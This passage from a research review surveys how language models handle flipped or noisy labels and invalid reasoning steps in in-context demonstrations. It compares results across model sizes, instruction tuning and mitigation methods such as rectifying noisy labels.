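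Even after 16 demonstrations all labelled "cat", Pythia-1B recognised none of the dogs, compared with 65% after balanced labels. Liu cites *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* by Agarwal and colleagues (2024) as evidence that many demonstrations can overcome a model's biases, but leaves open whether they would overcome this one. With flipped labels, a model that overcame its bias from training would copy the false labels more consistently, though Kossen, Gal and Rainforth never saw that bias disappear completely.

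Enough flipped labels can influence even quite small models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, every model gave the flipped answer more often as the number of examples grew on tasks that test contextual understanding, including Zamba2 and Mamba2 models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. Transformers gained the most. This increase is evidence that the demonstrations have an effect, but a model can show it and still give the ordinary answer more often than the flipped one.

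### Flipped labels in larger models

Wei and colleagues tested five model families on six two-class tasks, with sixteen demonstrations per class, and flipped an increasing share of the labels. They scored every answer against the correct label. If a model scores 80% with correctly labelled demonstrations, its score should fall to 20% if it follows the reversed labels equally well. A score near 50% means the demonstrations have led the model to drop the labels' usual meanings but not to adopt the reversed ones.

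| Models | Parameters | Accuracy with all labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, four sizes | 350 million to 175 billion | Not significantly below guessing |
| PaLM, three sizes | 8, 62 and 540 billion | As low as 31% |
| text-davinci-002 | Not published | 22.5% |

Small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat as the share of flipped labels rose, but large models' accuracy fell well below random guessing. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override the semantic prior emerges with scale. They had expected large models to find overriding it harder, because their priors are presumably stronger.

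Their use of "small" is partly circular, however, because they count even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as small on the grounds that it behaves like the smaller versions. The size of text-davinci-002 is unknown, and the model may differ from GPT-3 in other ways too. PaLM offers the cleanest comparison because its three versions share the same training data and procedure, but three sizes are too few to locate a threshold.

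A model may fail to follow flipped labels because it cannot work out the new mapping, or because the label words' usual meanings outweigh a mapping it has worked out. Tests that use "foo" and "bar" as labels help to separate these two explanations. Replacing the ordinary label words with "foo" and "bar" reduced accuracy more in small models than in large ones. On RTE, a test of whether a statement follows from a passage, PaLM stayed near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters but did much better with 540 billion. The two smaller versions could not learn the mapping even when the labels had no conflicting meaning, so a failure to follow flipped labels on this task would not show that they had a strong prior.

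When Wei and colleagues counted the flipped answer as correct, models still did better with arbitrary labels than with flipped ones in almost every case. The mapping is therefore harder to learn when it conflicts with the labels' ordinary meaning.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Pan and colleagues describe these abilities as task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model infers from the inputs and the available labels which task it faces, then answers from its training. The pairing of inputs with labels makes no difference:

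$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Here $x$ is the new input, and each $x_i$ is a demonstration with label $y_i$. A model that relied only on recognition would give the same answer if someone shuffled the labels among the demonstrations. In task learning, the model instead uses the pairs to learn a mapping that it did not see in training.

Pan and colleagues measured recognition by using random labels. They measured learning by replacing the labels with numbers and removing all wording that revealed the task. They randomly reassigned the numbers to classes for every prompt because numbers also carry some meaning for a model. For instance, models tend to associate "0" with "negative". They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets.

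Accuracy with random labels was about the same at every model size. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored around 10 points above guessing. Accuracy with numbers as labels rose steeply with model size, and in the large models it also rose with the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 model did as well with numbers as with correct natural labels. The gains were smaller on inference tasks than on sentiment tasks, which are easier.

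Together with the results of Wei and colleagues, this suggests why the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not follow flipped labels. The model could learn an arbitrary mapping from a modest number of examples, so the ordinary meanings of the label words were probably the main obstacle. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different datasets and prompts.

Flat accuracy with random labels does not prove that recognition stays constant with model size, because a larger model might recognise the task better but also follow the wrong labels more closely, which could cancel the gain. Pan and colleagues also question their own measure of learning. A model might infer that "0" stands for "negative" and then use what it learned about sentiment in pretraining, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

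This balance also depends on factors other than size. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that in-context learning tends to be worse when the competition is stronger. They also combined two small models adaptively, and the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters. Two models of the same size could therefore respond differently to false demonstrations because of differences in their training.

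### A theory of sensitivity to label noise

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) propose in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* that larger models use more features of the input, including unhelpful ones. They analysed a simplified transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. The rank $r$ of its attention matrix limits how many directions of the input it can use, and they treat $r$ as the model's size. They prove that the best model of rank $r$ uses the $r$ directions in which the inputs vary most.

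In the theory, wrong labels are correct values plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose a small model of rank $r$ already uses every direction that matters for the task. A larger model of rank $r'$ then has a higher expected error, by approximately

$$\frac{r' - r}{M}\left(S + \sigma^2\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of demonstrations and $S$ is the variance of the correct answers. With $r = 4$, $r' = 12$, $M = 16$ and $S = 1$, the larger model's extra error is 0.5 with correct labels and 1.0 when $\sigma^2 = 1$. If the task also depends on directions that the small model ignores, the larger model gains from using them and may do better overall.

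A second analysis reaches a similar result for a two-layer model with several heads, where the label depends on a pair of hidden features. If a small model covers $2^{\nu_1}$ features and a large one covers $2^{\nu_2}$, the noise that affects their answers has the ratio

$$\frac{\nu_1 + 1}{\nu_2 + 1}$$

If the small model covers two features and the large model covers eight, then $\nu_1 = 1$ and $\nu_2 = 3$, so the small model is exposed to half as much noise as the large one.

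This theory suits random labels better than flipped ones. In the regression formula, random noise averages out as $M$ grows. A prompt with every label flipped has a reversed rule and no such noise, so more demonstrations make the rule clearer. The formula therefore does not explain the widening gap that Halawi and colleagues found with permuted labels, or predict that text-davinci-002 would give the reversed answer most of the time.

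Shi and colleagues nevertheless tested it with flipped labels, using Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on five two-class tasks. Accuracy fell further in the larger models, while the small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and was seldom worse than guessing. In a separate check, they added an irrelevant sentence from a maths problem to each film review. In the final layer, Llama 2 13B linked the label mainly to the review, while Llama 2 70B attended to both the review and the added sentence. This is consistent with larger models using more of the input, but attention in one layer doesn't show that the extra sentence changed any answers.

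### Why overthinking seemed unaffected by size

Halawi and colleagues report that model size does not seem to affect overthinking. Their evidence includes counts, for four Pythia models, of the datasets where an earlier layer answered better than the full model when the demonstrations had permuted labels.

| Model | Exit after layer | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 14 | 11 of 16 |
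| Pythia-2.8B | 13 | 12 of 16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5 | 11 of 16 |
| Pythia-12B | 16 | 11 of 16 |

This is consistent with the strong effect of size on flipped labels, because the two studies measure different things. Halawi and colleagues test whether an earlier layer gives better answers than the last one, while Wei and colleagues measure how far the final answers reverse. A model whose accuracy falls from 55% to 50% in its late layers shows overthinking, as does one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, but only the second has learned to apply the reversed rule.

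The two studies also tested models of different sizes. Those in Halawi and colleagues' study had 410 million to 20 billion parameters, whereas Wei and colleagues found their clearest reversals in text-davinci-002 and PaLM, which goes up to 540 billion. Neither study decoded the intermediate layers of text-davinci-002 or PaLM, so overthinking might still be more severe in them.

The Pythia counts are also too coarse to detect a moderate effect of size, since 11 wins out of 16 could be chance. For Pythia-6.9B, the chosen exit comes before the model's critical layer, layer 9, so the early exit's advantage may have little to do with late layers overriding a correct answer. Llama 2 7B improved on all 16 datasets at its exit layer, so the difference between model families is larger than any difference between sizes within Pythia.

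Different scoring methods may also explain part of the apparent disagreement. Wei and colleagues used ordinary accuracy, while Halawi and colleagues used calibrated accuracy, which can show a reversal that ordinary accuracy misses. Even the six-billion-parameter GPT-J had a calibrated accuracy much worse than guessing on film reviews when the labels in its prompt were flipped. Smaller models may therefore respond to flipped labels more than their ordinary accuracy suggests.

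### Demonstrations against word meaning in Qwen3

Gao and Gao repeated their test with normal and flipped label words on four sizes of Qwen3 base model from 2025. As before, $R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and $P$ is the part that follows the words' meaning.

Qwen3-8B had an average margin of 6.74 nats with normal labels, where both parts favour the same answer, and 1.05 nats with flipped labels, where they oppose each other. This gives two equations:

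$$R + P = 6.74, \qquad R - P = 1.05$$

Adding them gives $2R = 7.79$, so $R$ is about 3.90. Subtracting them gives $2P = 5.69$, so $P$ is about 2.85 and $P/R$ is 0.73. The same calculation works for the other sizes.

| Parameters | Normal labels | Flipped labels | $R$ | $P$ | $P/R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
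| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 |

The influence of word meaning more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, which supports the assumption that larger models have stronger priors. The influence of the demonstrations grows more, by a factor of about 3.6, so the larger models lean towards the flipped label. In the smallest model, the two influences almost cancel. A margin of 1.05 nats makes the flipped label about 2.9 times as probable as the ordinary one, or 74% against 26% if these were the only two options. These probabilities apply to a prompt with the average margin, and the share of prompts on which Qwen3-8B follows the flipped labels could be different.

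Gao and Gao also looked for brake heads, which reduce the influence of word meaning, by removing heads in the upper half of each model one at a time. The summed effect of the brake heads on $P$ rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest, and Gao and Gao suggest that these heads help larger models follow flipped labels. The summed effect of the reader heads also rose with size, from 2.1 to 5.9 nats, and four models are too few to tell whether the brake heads or the reader heads explain the larger models' behavior. The signal that activates the reader heads did not become steadily stronger with size.

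Wei and colleagues' pattern thus appears among models of at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the GPT-3 model they saw fail to override the words' meaning. Parameter count is a poor guide when the models come from different generations and the tasks differ. Gao and Gao used short sentences and fairly simple distinctions, such as English versus Spanish, while Wei and colleagues' tasks included inference and hate speech.

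Krishna Kumar is more sceptical about models of this size, concluding that flipped demonstrations cannot teach them a coherent reversed classifier. The study reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across eight tasks and eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. This rate cannot simply be the share of flipped answers, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the flipped label for 52.6% of film reviews, so a rate of zero does not mean that the demonstrations had no influence. One would also expect a result near 50% if the demonstrations and the words' meaning had about equal influence, as they do in the smaller Qwen3 models.

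In Liu's results, Pythia-1B and Qwen3-8B both recognised none of the dogs after uniform labels. The difference between balanced and uniform labels was larger in Qwen3-8B (86 points) than in Pythia-1B (56 points) only because Qwen3-8B was more accurate after balanced labels.

None of these studies tested a recent model with more than 20 billion parameters. Wei, Pan and Shi and their colleagues tested models that large, but those models date from 2023 or earlier. The recent models that Gao and Gao and Liu tested have at most eight billion parameters.

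### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning further trains a language model on tasks phrased as instructions. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, at all three sizes. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, tuning improved accuracy, most clearly in the smallest model, where Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than PaLM and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. With flipped labels, the tuned models never did worse than guessing, whereas PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models better at learning new mappings but increases their use of ordinary meaning even more.

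That outcome may depend on the kind of tuning. Flan-PaLM's training used natural-language labels, which gave it practice in applying their usual meaning. But text-davinci-002, which reversed most of its answers to follow flipped labels, was also trained to follow instructions. It belongs to OpenAI's InstructGPT family, which Wei and colleagues left out of their comparison because they could not tell whether tuning was the family's only difference from GPT-3.

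In Qwen3-4B, tuning strengthened both influences by similar amounts. Gao and Gao measured the following margins in the base model and its instruction-tuned version.

| Model | $R$ | $P$ | $P/R$ | Normal labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 | 5.40 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B instruct | 7.30 | 6.75 | 0.92 | 14.05 | 0.55 |

The last two values for the tuned model follow from adding and subtracting $R$ and $P$. Both $R$ and $P$ grew by a factor of about 2.5, so tuning mostly made the model more confident without changing which influence was stronger. $P/R$ rose slightly, in the direction that Wei and colleagues report, but the average margin still slightly favours the flipped label. Gao and Gao had predicted that only $P$ would grow.

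The mechanism also seems to persist after tuning. At the last token of the tuned model, Gao and Gao kept active only the 189 heads they had identified in the base model. This preserved 79% of $R$, while a random set of the same size preserved none.

Halawi and colleagues also found overthinking in instruction-tuned versions of three of their models. When the demonstrations had permuted labels, exiting at an early layer outperformed the full model on 12 of 16 datasets for the tuned GPT-2 XL, 13 for GPT-J and 11 for GPT-NeoX. For the untuned models, exiting at the layers chosen for this comparison improved results on 13, 15 and 14 datasets, respectively. In the tuned GPT-NeoX, the accuracies after correct and permuted labels diverged between layers 10 and 13. These tuned versions are public releases from 2023, and the results may not apply to current chat models, which receive more extensive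 training.

Shi and colleagues found that flipped labels lowered accuracy in both base and chat versions of Llama, with a similar or stronger effect in the base versions. For chat models, the layout of the prompt also matters. In Liu's experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 52 to 87 points lower with uniform labels than with balanced ones when the demonstrations appeared as plain text. Putting the demonstrations in each model's own chat format reduced the gap to 18 points for the Llama model and reversed it for the Qwen model, which scored higher with uniform labels. Liu suspects that the chat format changes the model's output probabilities in ways that interact unpredictably with the pattern of labels.

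## Examples with invalid reasoning steps

In a labelled film review, only the label can be wrong. Demonstrations for multi-step problems often include the reasoning before the answer, so the steps can be wrong even when the answer is right. Models copy wrong steps less readily than flipped labels, but wrong steps can still greatly reduce accuracy, especially when the task is unfamiliar or the prompt contains many of them.

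### Chain-of-thought demonstrations

Jason Wei and others introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. Each demonstration consists of a question, a rationale (the reasoning steps) and an answer. The model then writes its own rationale for the new question before it answers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, express the two stages as

$$P(r, a \mid X, q) = P(r \mid X, q)\; P(a \mid X, q, r)$$

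where $X$ stands for the demonstrations, $q$ for the new question, $r$ for the model's rationale and $a$ for its answer. Faulty demonstrations can affect either stage. They can lead the model to reason badly, or to give an answer that doesn't follow from its own reasoning.

The table shows four versions of a demonstration for the same question: if Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35, how many are left? Three of the versions adapt prompts from *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022), the exception being the one with a wrong final answer.

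| Version | Rationale | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Together they have 32 + 42 = 74. They eat 35, which leaves 74 − 35 = 39. | 39 |
| Invalid steps, right answer | Her sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more. As 10 + 35 = 45, they have 45 − 6 = 39 left. | 39 |
| Irrelevant steps | Patricia wants 19 + 31 = 50 inches of hair. She has 29, so it must grow 50 − 29 = 21. | 21 |
| Wrong final answer | Together they have 32 + 42 = 74. They eat 35, which leaves 74 − 35 = 39. | 52 |

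The irrelevant steps solve a different problem correctly, but their answer, 21, is wrong for the question about chocolates.

### Validity, relevance and order

Wang and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 eight demonstrations and tested it on 800 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When the demonstrations contained only answers, the model solved 15.4% of the problems. Adding valid reasoning steps raised this to 48.5%, and adding invalid ones raised it to 39.5%, so invalid steps gave about 73% of the improvement that valid steps did. Seven of the eight invalid demonstrations ended in the right answer.

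The model did not imitate the bad logic, and when it reached the right answer, its own steps were almost always sound. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had learned to reason during training and that the demonstrations mainly showed it the output format, much as Min and colleagues had argued for random labels.

They also consider a systematic difference between the two prompts unlikely, but their own count contradicts this. Exactly one of the prompts led to the right answer on 196 of the 800 questions, and on 134 of these it was the valid one. If the prompts were equally good, a split this uneven would almost never occur.

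Other changes to the rationales lowered accuracy more than invalid logic did. The researchers separated the numbers and equations from the surrounding text, then either put them in the wrong order or made them irrelevant to the question. The table gives text-davinci-002's accuracy in percent.

| Change to the rationale | Numbers only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | 35.8 | 25.8 | 23.1 |
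| Irrelevant to the question | 27.5 | 32.8 | 11.0 |

The fall to 11.0% is hard to interpret, because irrelevant numbers also make the example answers wrong. When only the text was irrelevant, the answers stayed correct, but accuracy still fell by 15.7 points, compared with 9.0 for invalid logic. Relevance therefore seems to matter more than validity, though by less than the fall to 11.0% suggests.

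The model did copy these faults. After demonstrations with irrelevant numbers and text, 15 of the 20 rationales the researchers inspected had nothing to do with the question, and many kept returning to topics such as cats and dogs. After demonstrations with the text in the wrong order, 14 of 20 were also out of order. A model can therefore imitate faulty reasoning when the demonstrated rationales are irrelevant to their questions or have their steps in the wrong order.

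A rationale is relevant here if it addresses its own question. Demonstrations that meet this condition can help even when they come from a different task. Yang and colleagues gave Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models GSM8K problems after demonstrations from other tasks, such as judging sentences about sport. The models still reasoned about the maths, and some of these prompts worked almost as well as maths demonstrations.

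Results for other models suggest that demonstrations affect a model less when it has been trained more on the task. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent. In the last column, both the numbers and the text in the demonstrations are irrelevant.

| Model | Answers only | Valid steps | Invalid steps | Irrelevant steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 16.2 |
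| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 16.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

Flan-PaLM's instruction tuning included written-out reasoning on arithmetic and factual questions. The model did equally well with every kind of rationale in the prompt, apparently because it used almost none of their content.

### Harder tasks and wrong facts

Critics objected that such results came from a few fairly easy tasks. In response, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. For each task, they wrote three demonstrations with invalid reasoning but correct answers. On average across the tasks, demonstrations with valid reasoning worked best, followed closely by those with invalid reasoning, which beat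 demonstrations with answers only.

The researchers also found logical errors in at least three of the published prompts that they had planned to use as valid examples. One prompt changed −41 to −61 without explanation, multiplied it by −3 and gave the result as 123, which is the right answer to the original problem, although −61 times −3 is 183.

The invalid examples still contain useful material. The Boolean expressions example begins with the correct order of operations, then turns a double "not" into a single one on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives. A model could follow the stated rule and ignore the mistake. The study also covers only one model, and the best type of prompt varied by task.

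In an earlier study, *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) found that the effect of wrong steps varied greatly between tasks. They prompted a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM with rationales that contained errors, such as 5 + 3 = 7 or a date four days later instead of two.

| Task | Answers only | Correct rationales | Wrong rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 |
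| Dates | 31.6 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Sports | 71.1 | 93.7 | 46.0 |

In the sports task, the model judges whether a sentence about a player is plausible. A correct rationale names the player's sport and the activity's sport, and the answer is "yes" if they match. The researchers replaced the activity's sport with a wrong one, for example soccer instead of basketball. This halved PaLM's accuracy to 46%, far below its score without any rationale. The researchers suggest that the model may have been actively producing wrong answers, but 46% is also close to the accuracy of guessing.

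An addition error in a word problem leaves the method visible. In the sports task, the whole method is to compare the two sports, and when a fact is false, the comparison no longer supports the answer. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between the tasks, though the experiment did not test it separately.

### Errors in an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic

Demonstrations should matter more when a model can't already do the task. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested tasks including addition in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8. They gave a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 three demonstrations and kept all the example questions and answers correct.

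In base 9, for instance, 86 + 57 is 154. A correct rationale starts with 6 + 7 = 13 and converts this to the digit 4 with a carry of 1. The corrupted version adds the line 13 + 8 = 21, then continues from 13 as if the extra line weren't there. At the highest level of corruption, about six of a rationale's 14 steps are inaccurate. Another condition adds true but irrelevant facts, such as the names of the oceans.

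| Task | No demonstrations | Correct rationales | Many irrelevant steps | Few inaccurate steps | Many inaccurate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 6.0 |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5 | 23.9 | 10.7 | 14.0 | 3.6 |
| Commands into action sequences | 8.8 | 32.7 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 22.7 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 41.4 | 36.7 | 28.3 |

On base-9 problems, demonstrations with many inaccurate steps gave GPT-3.5 no benefit, even though their final answers were correct. Randomness in how the model picks words did not cause the loss, because accuracy still fell from 61.0% to 5.0% when the researchers set the sampling temperature to zero. Google's Gemini Pro solved 88.0% of the base-9 problems after correct rationales, but its accuracy fell by 66.8 percentage points at a medium level of corruption.

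Adding demonstrations did not correct the problem. GPT-3.5's base-9 accuracy rose from 24.8% with one correct demonstration to 46.4% with three, but fell from 11.3% with one heavily corrupted demonstration to 6.0% with three.

Moving whole rationales from one demonstration to another did much less harm, lowering base-9 accuracy from 46.4% to 34.5%. Each rationale was then paired with the wrong question but still showed a correct base-9 addition. GPT-3.5 seems to have learned the procedure from the steps, so errors inside the steps lowered accuracy more than a mismatch between steps and question.

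### Contrastive demonstrations

Wrong reasoning can also help if the prompt labels it as wrong. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 demonstrations with both a correct explanation and an incorrect one under the heading "Wrong Explanation". They made the wrong explanations automatically by shuffling the numbers, equations or names within the correct ones.

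With four demonstrations per prompt, accuracy rose on all seven datasets. It went from 69.2% to 79.0% on GSM8K and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions that require combining several facts. Chia and colleagues argue that ordinary demonstrations don't show a model which mistakes to avoid.

Their preliminary results fit this explanation poorly. Explanations with ordinary logical mistakes raised GSM8K accuracy to 76.0%, while explanations about an unrelated topic raised it to 80.2%. If the model were learning which mistakes to avoid, one would expect the logical mistakes to help at least as much, because models seldom switch to an unrelated topic when answering a question.

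Chia and colleagues also did not test prompts with two correct explanations per question, or with the same wrong explanations under a neutral heading. Either control could show whether the gain depends on marking the errors. Ordinary rationales were also a weak baseline on some datasets. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, GPT-3.5 scored 67.2% with ordinary rationales, 69.3% with answers only, and 81.6% with contrastive demonstrations.

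Zhou and colleagues tested contrastive prompting on their corrupted rationales by adding one correct demonstration. Base-9 accuracy at the highest level of corruption rose from 6.0% to 30.7%. The correct demonstration may account for some of this gain by itself, because it shows the right procedure.

### Why models copy labels more readily than steps

False labels make the answers in the demonstrations wrong, whereas most studies of wrong reasoning steps keep those answers correct. Yang and colleagues compared the two by corrupting either the answers or the steps. They used up to 40 demonstrations and tested open models from 2024 with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

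In one of their tasks, Coin Flip, the model must say whether a coin still shows heads after several people have each either flipped it or left it alone. The researchers corrupted the answers by swapping "yes" and "no", and the steps by negating the verbs, for example by changing "flipped" to "not flipped". Accuracy fell sharply as they added demonstrations with swapped answers, and the models began to reverse their answers systematically. Accuracy stayed fairly stable when the demonstrations had corrupted steps but correct answers.

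This is the best evidence that right answers protect a model from copying. The swapped answers came after valid rationales, so correct reasoning did not prevent the reversal. However, the corrupted steps were crude, and a model might treat a phrase like "not is" as a grammatical error.

The protection did not extend to tasks with open-ended answers. On GSM8K and on questions about dates, four or five faulty demonstrations had little effect on accuracy, but 40 cut it roughly in half, whether the answers or the steps were wrong. Wang and colleagues may therefore have found a small effect from invalid steps partly because they used only eight demonstrations.

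*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests errors in the reasoning supplied for the question the model has to answer, rather than in the demonstrations. The reasoning ends in an explicit answer line, which again mattered more than the steps. A three-billion-parameter model was right 95% of the time when the steps were corrupted and the answer line was right, but only 40% of the time when the steps were correct and the answer line was wrong.

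Errors in reasoning steps can matter more when the model has to continue from them than when they appear in earlier examples about different problems, because a wrong number in an unfinished solution becomes part of the next calculation. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, inserted errors into reasoning chains and found that mathematical errors lowered small models' accuracy by 50 to 60% and larger models' accuracy by less.

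Another possible reason is that permuted labels repeat the same error, whereas the invalid steps that Wang and colleagues wrote contain a different error each time. One demonstration subtracts where it should add, while another multiplies 3 by 2 and then subtracts an unexplained 1. The demonstrations therefore share no rule that the model could apply to the next problem, and copying an answer such as 39 is seldom useful.

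None of these studies compares consistent and inconsistent errors in the steps for the same problems, although researchers have tested the role of consistency for labels by comparing permuted labels with random ones. Yang and colleagues come closest. For GSM8K, they always swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division, a rule the model could follow. But they report only that accuracy fell, not whether the models began to swap the operations themselves. Jiao and colleagues, who studied arithmetic rules, do show that a model can apply a corrupted rule to new numbers, even after a single false example.

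Labels also differ from steps in that flipped labels can define a new task, while an invalid step doesn't change what addition means. A model that can already add gains little from following such a step. In base 9, however, GPT-3.5 needed the demonstrations to learn the method.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Flan-PaLM, which was trained on similar reasoning, was unaffected by the errors, while GPT-3.5 lost almost all its accuracy in base 9. But the two experiments differed in their models and errors as well as in how familiar the task was. Corrupted demonstrations can also reduce accuracy on a task the model can already partly do. GPT-3.5 answered 40.0% of questions about family relations correctly without demonstrations, but only 28.3% after heavily corrupted ones.

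### Demonstrations for reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length before answering often do worse when given demonstrations, even correct ones. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, with up to 32 billion parameters. For each question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection with high-quality solutions and put them in the prompt.

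| Test | Loss with one demonstration | Loss with three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | About 6 to 16 points | Up to 35 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 1 to 5 points | 4 to 8 points |

The researchers attribute part of the loss to copying. In one case, both the demonstration and the new problem used the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration split the digits into two groups that each summed to about 18, to make the difference between two numbers small. This step was valid there, but the model copied it into a problem about divisibility by 22, where it does not apply.

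This kind of copying depends on how similar the two problems look, so it may also occur when the demonstration contains false steps. The experiment used only good solutions, so it does not show whether reasoning models would notice errors in a demonstration. This matters less in practice if users leave out demonstrations. DeepSeek evaluated its R1 model without them, and OpenAI advised against chain-of-thought prompts for its o-series models.

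### Training on faulty reasoning

Results from fine-tuning on faulty reasoning do not carry over directly to prompts, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long solutions written by another model. They corrupted the solutions in different ways and measured average accuracy on four maths tests.

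| Training solutions | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Half of the digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of the digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. Their results with up to 70% random digits support this, as does the finding that shuffling the steps eliminated the whole gain. The order of the steps mattered more than local errors, as in Wang and colleagues' prompts. But the content must matter somewhat, because the model trained on solutions with only random digits solved almost no problems.

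Solutions with wrong final answers may also contain many correct steps before the mistake, so the small loss of 3.2 points does not show that a model learns equally well from reasoning that is wrong throughout. The 3.2-point figure is imprecise because one of the four tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes its score by 3.3 points.

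## Ways to reduce the copying of errors

A model that ignored its demonstrations would be unaffected by false labels but would lose the benefit of correct ones. Evaluating a remedy therefore requires measuring both how much it raises accuracy after false demonstrations and how much it lowers accuracy after correct ones.

The crudest remedy is to leave the demonstrations out, which is hard to beat when the model already knows the task. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews, this would raise accuracy by 43.0 points where the labels are flipped and lower it by 2.1 points where they are correct. For GPT-J on TREC question types, it would lower accuracy in both cases, because even randomly labelled demonstrations improved accuracy overall.

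How much the cost matters depends on how common false demonstrations are. Suppose a remedy gains $g$ points after false demonstrations and loses $c$ points after correct ones, and a share $p$ of all prompts contains false ones. Average accuracy then changes by

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,c$$

The remedy pays off when $p$ is greater than $c/(g+c)$. For Llama on film reviews, this break-even share is 2.1/45.1, or about 5%.

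### Filtering and correcting demonstrations

Demonstrations often come from labelled datasets, which contain mistakes. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, simulated this by randomly changing up to half of a dataset's labels. For each new input, a program retrieved ten relevant examples as demonstrations. The researchers assumed that a tenth of the training data had reliable labels and trained helper models on that tenth.

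Selection and reordering use a BERT classifier to estimate how likely each label is to be correct. Selection drops demonstrations whose labels get a confidence below 0.3, while reordering moves doubtful ones to the start of the prompt, where they should have less influence. Rectification instead uses a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, which reads all ten demonstrations together and writes a corrected list of labels. The table shows the percentage accuracy of GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model.

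| Method | MRPC, clean labels | MRPC, half wrong | Hate speech, clean labels | Hate speech, half wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 52.5 | 65.7 | 50.3 |
| Selection | 44.6 | 32.8 | 61.5 | 57.7 |
| Reordering | 52.7 | 34.3 | 69.7 | 58.5 |
| Rectification | 71.1 | 67.4 | 64.2 | 64.0 |

Rectification repaired most of the damage with little or no downside. On MRPC, selection and reordering were worse than doing nothing, even with clean labels. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's errors, but it labelled 81.9% of the MRPC demonstrations correctly, close to the 83.8% that rectification achieved at the highest noise level. The larger problem may be how selection and reordering use the classifier. If it is less sure about one class, selection removes mostly demonstrations with that label, and reordering moves them away from the question. The prompt then favours the other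 label, much as in Liu's prompts with one repeated label.

When half the labels in a two-class task are wrong at random, they carry no information about the true classes, so the rectifier has to identify the classes from the texts. It got 83.8% of the MRPC labels and 94.1% of the hate speech labels right, well above GPT-Neo's final accuracy. The comparison favours the rectifier because its training data came from the same collection as the demonstrations. Still, using such a rectifier to answer the questions directly might work better.

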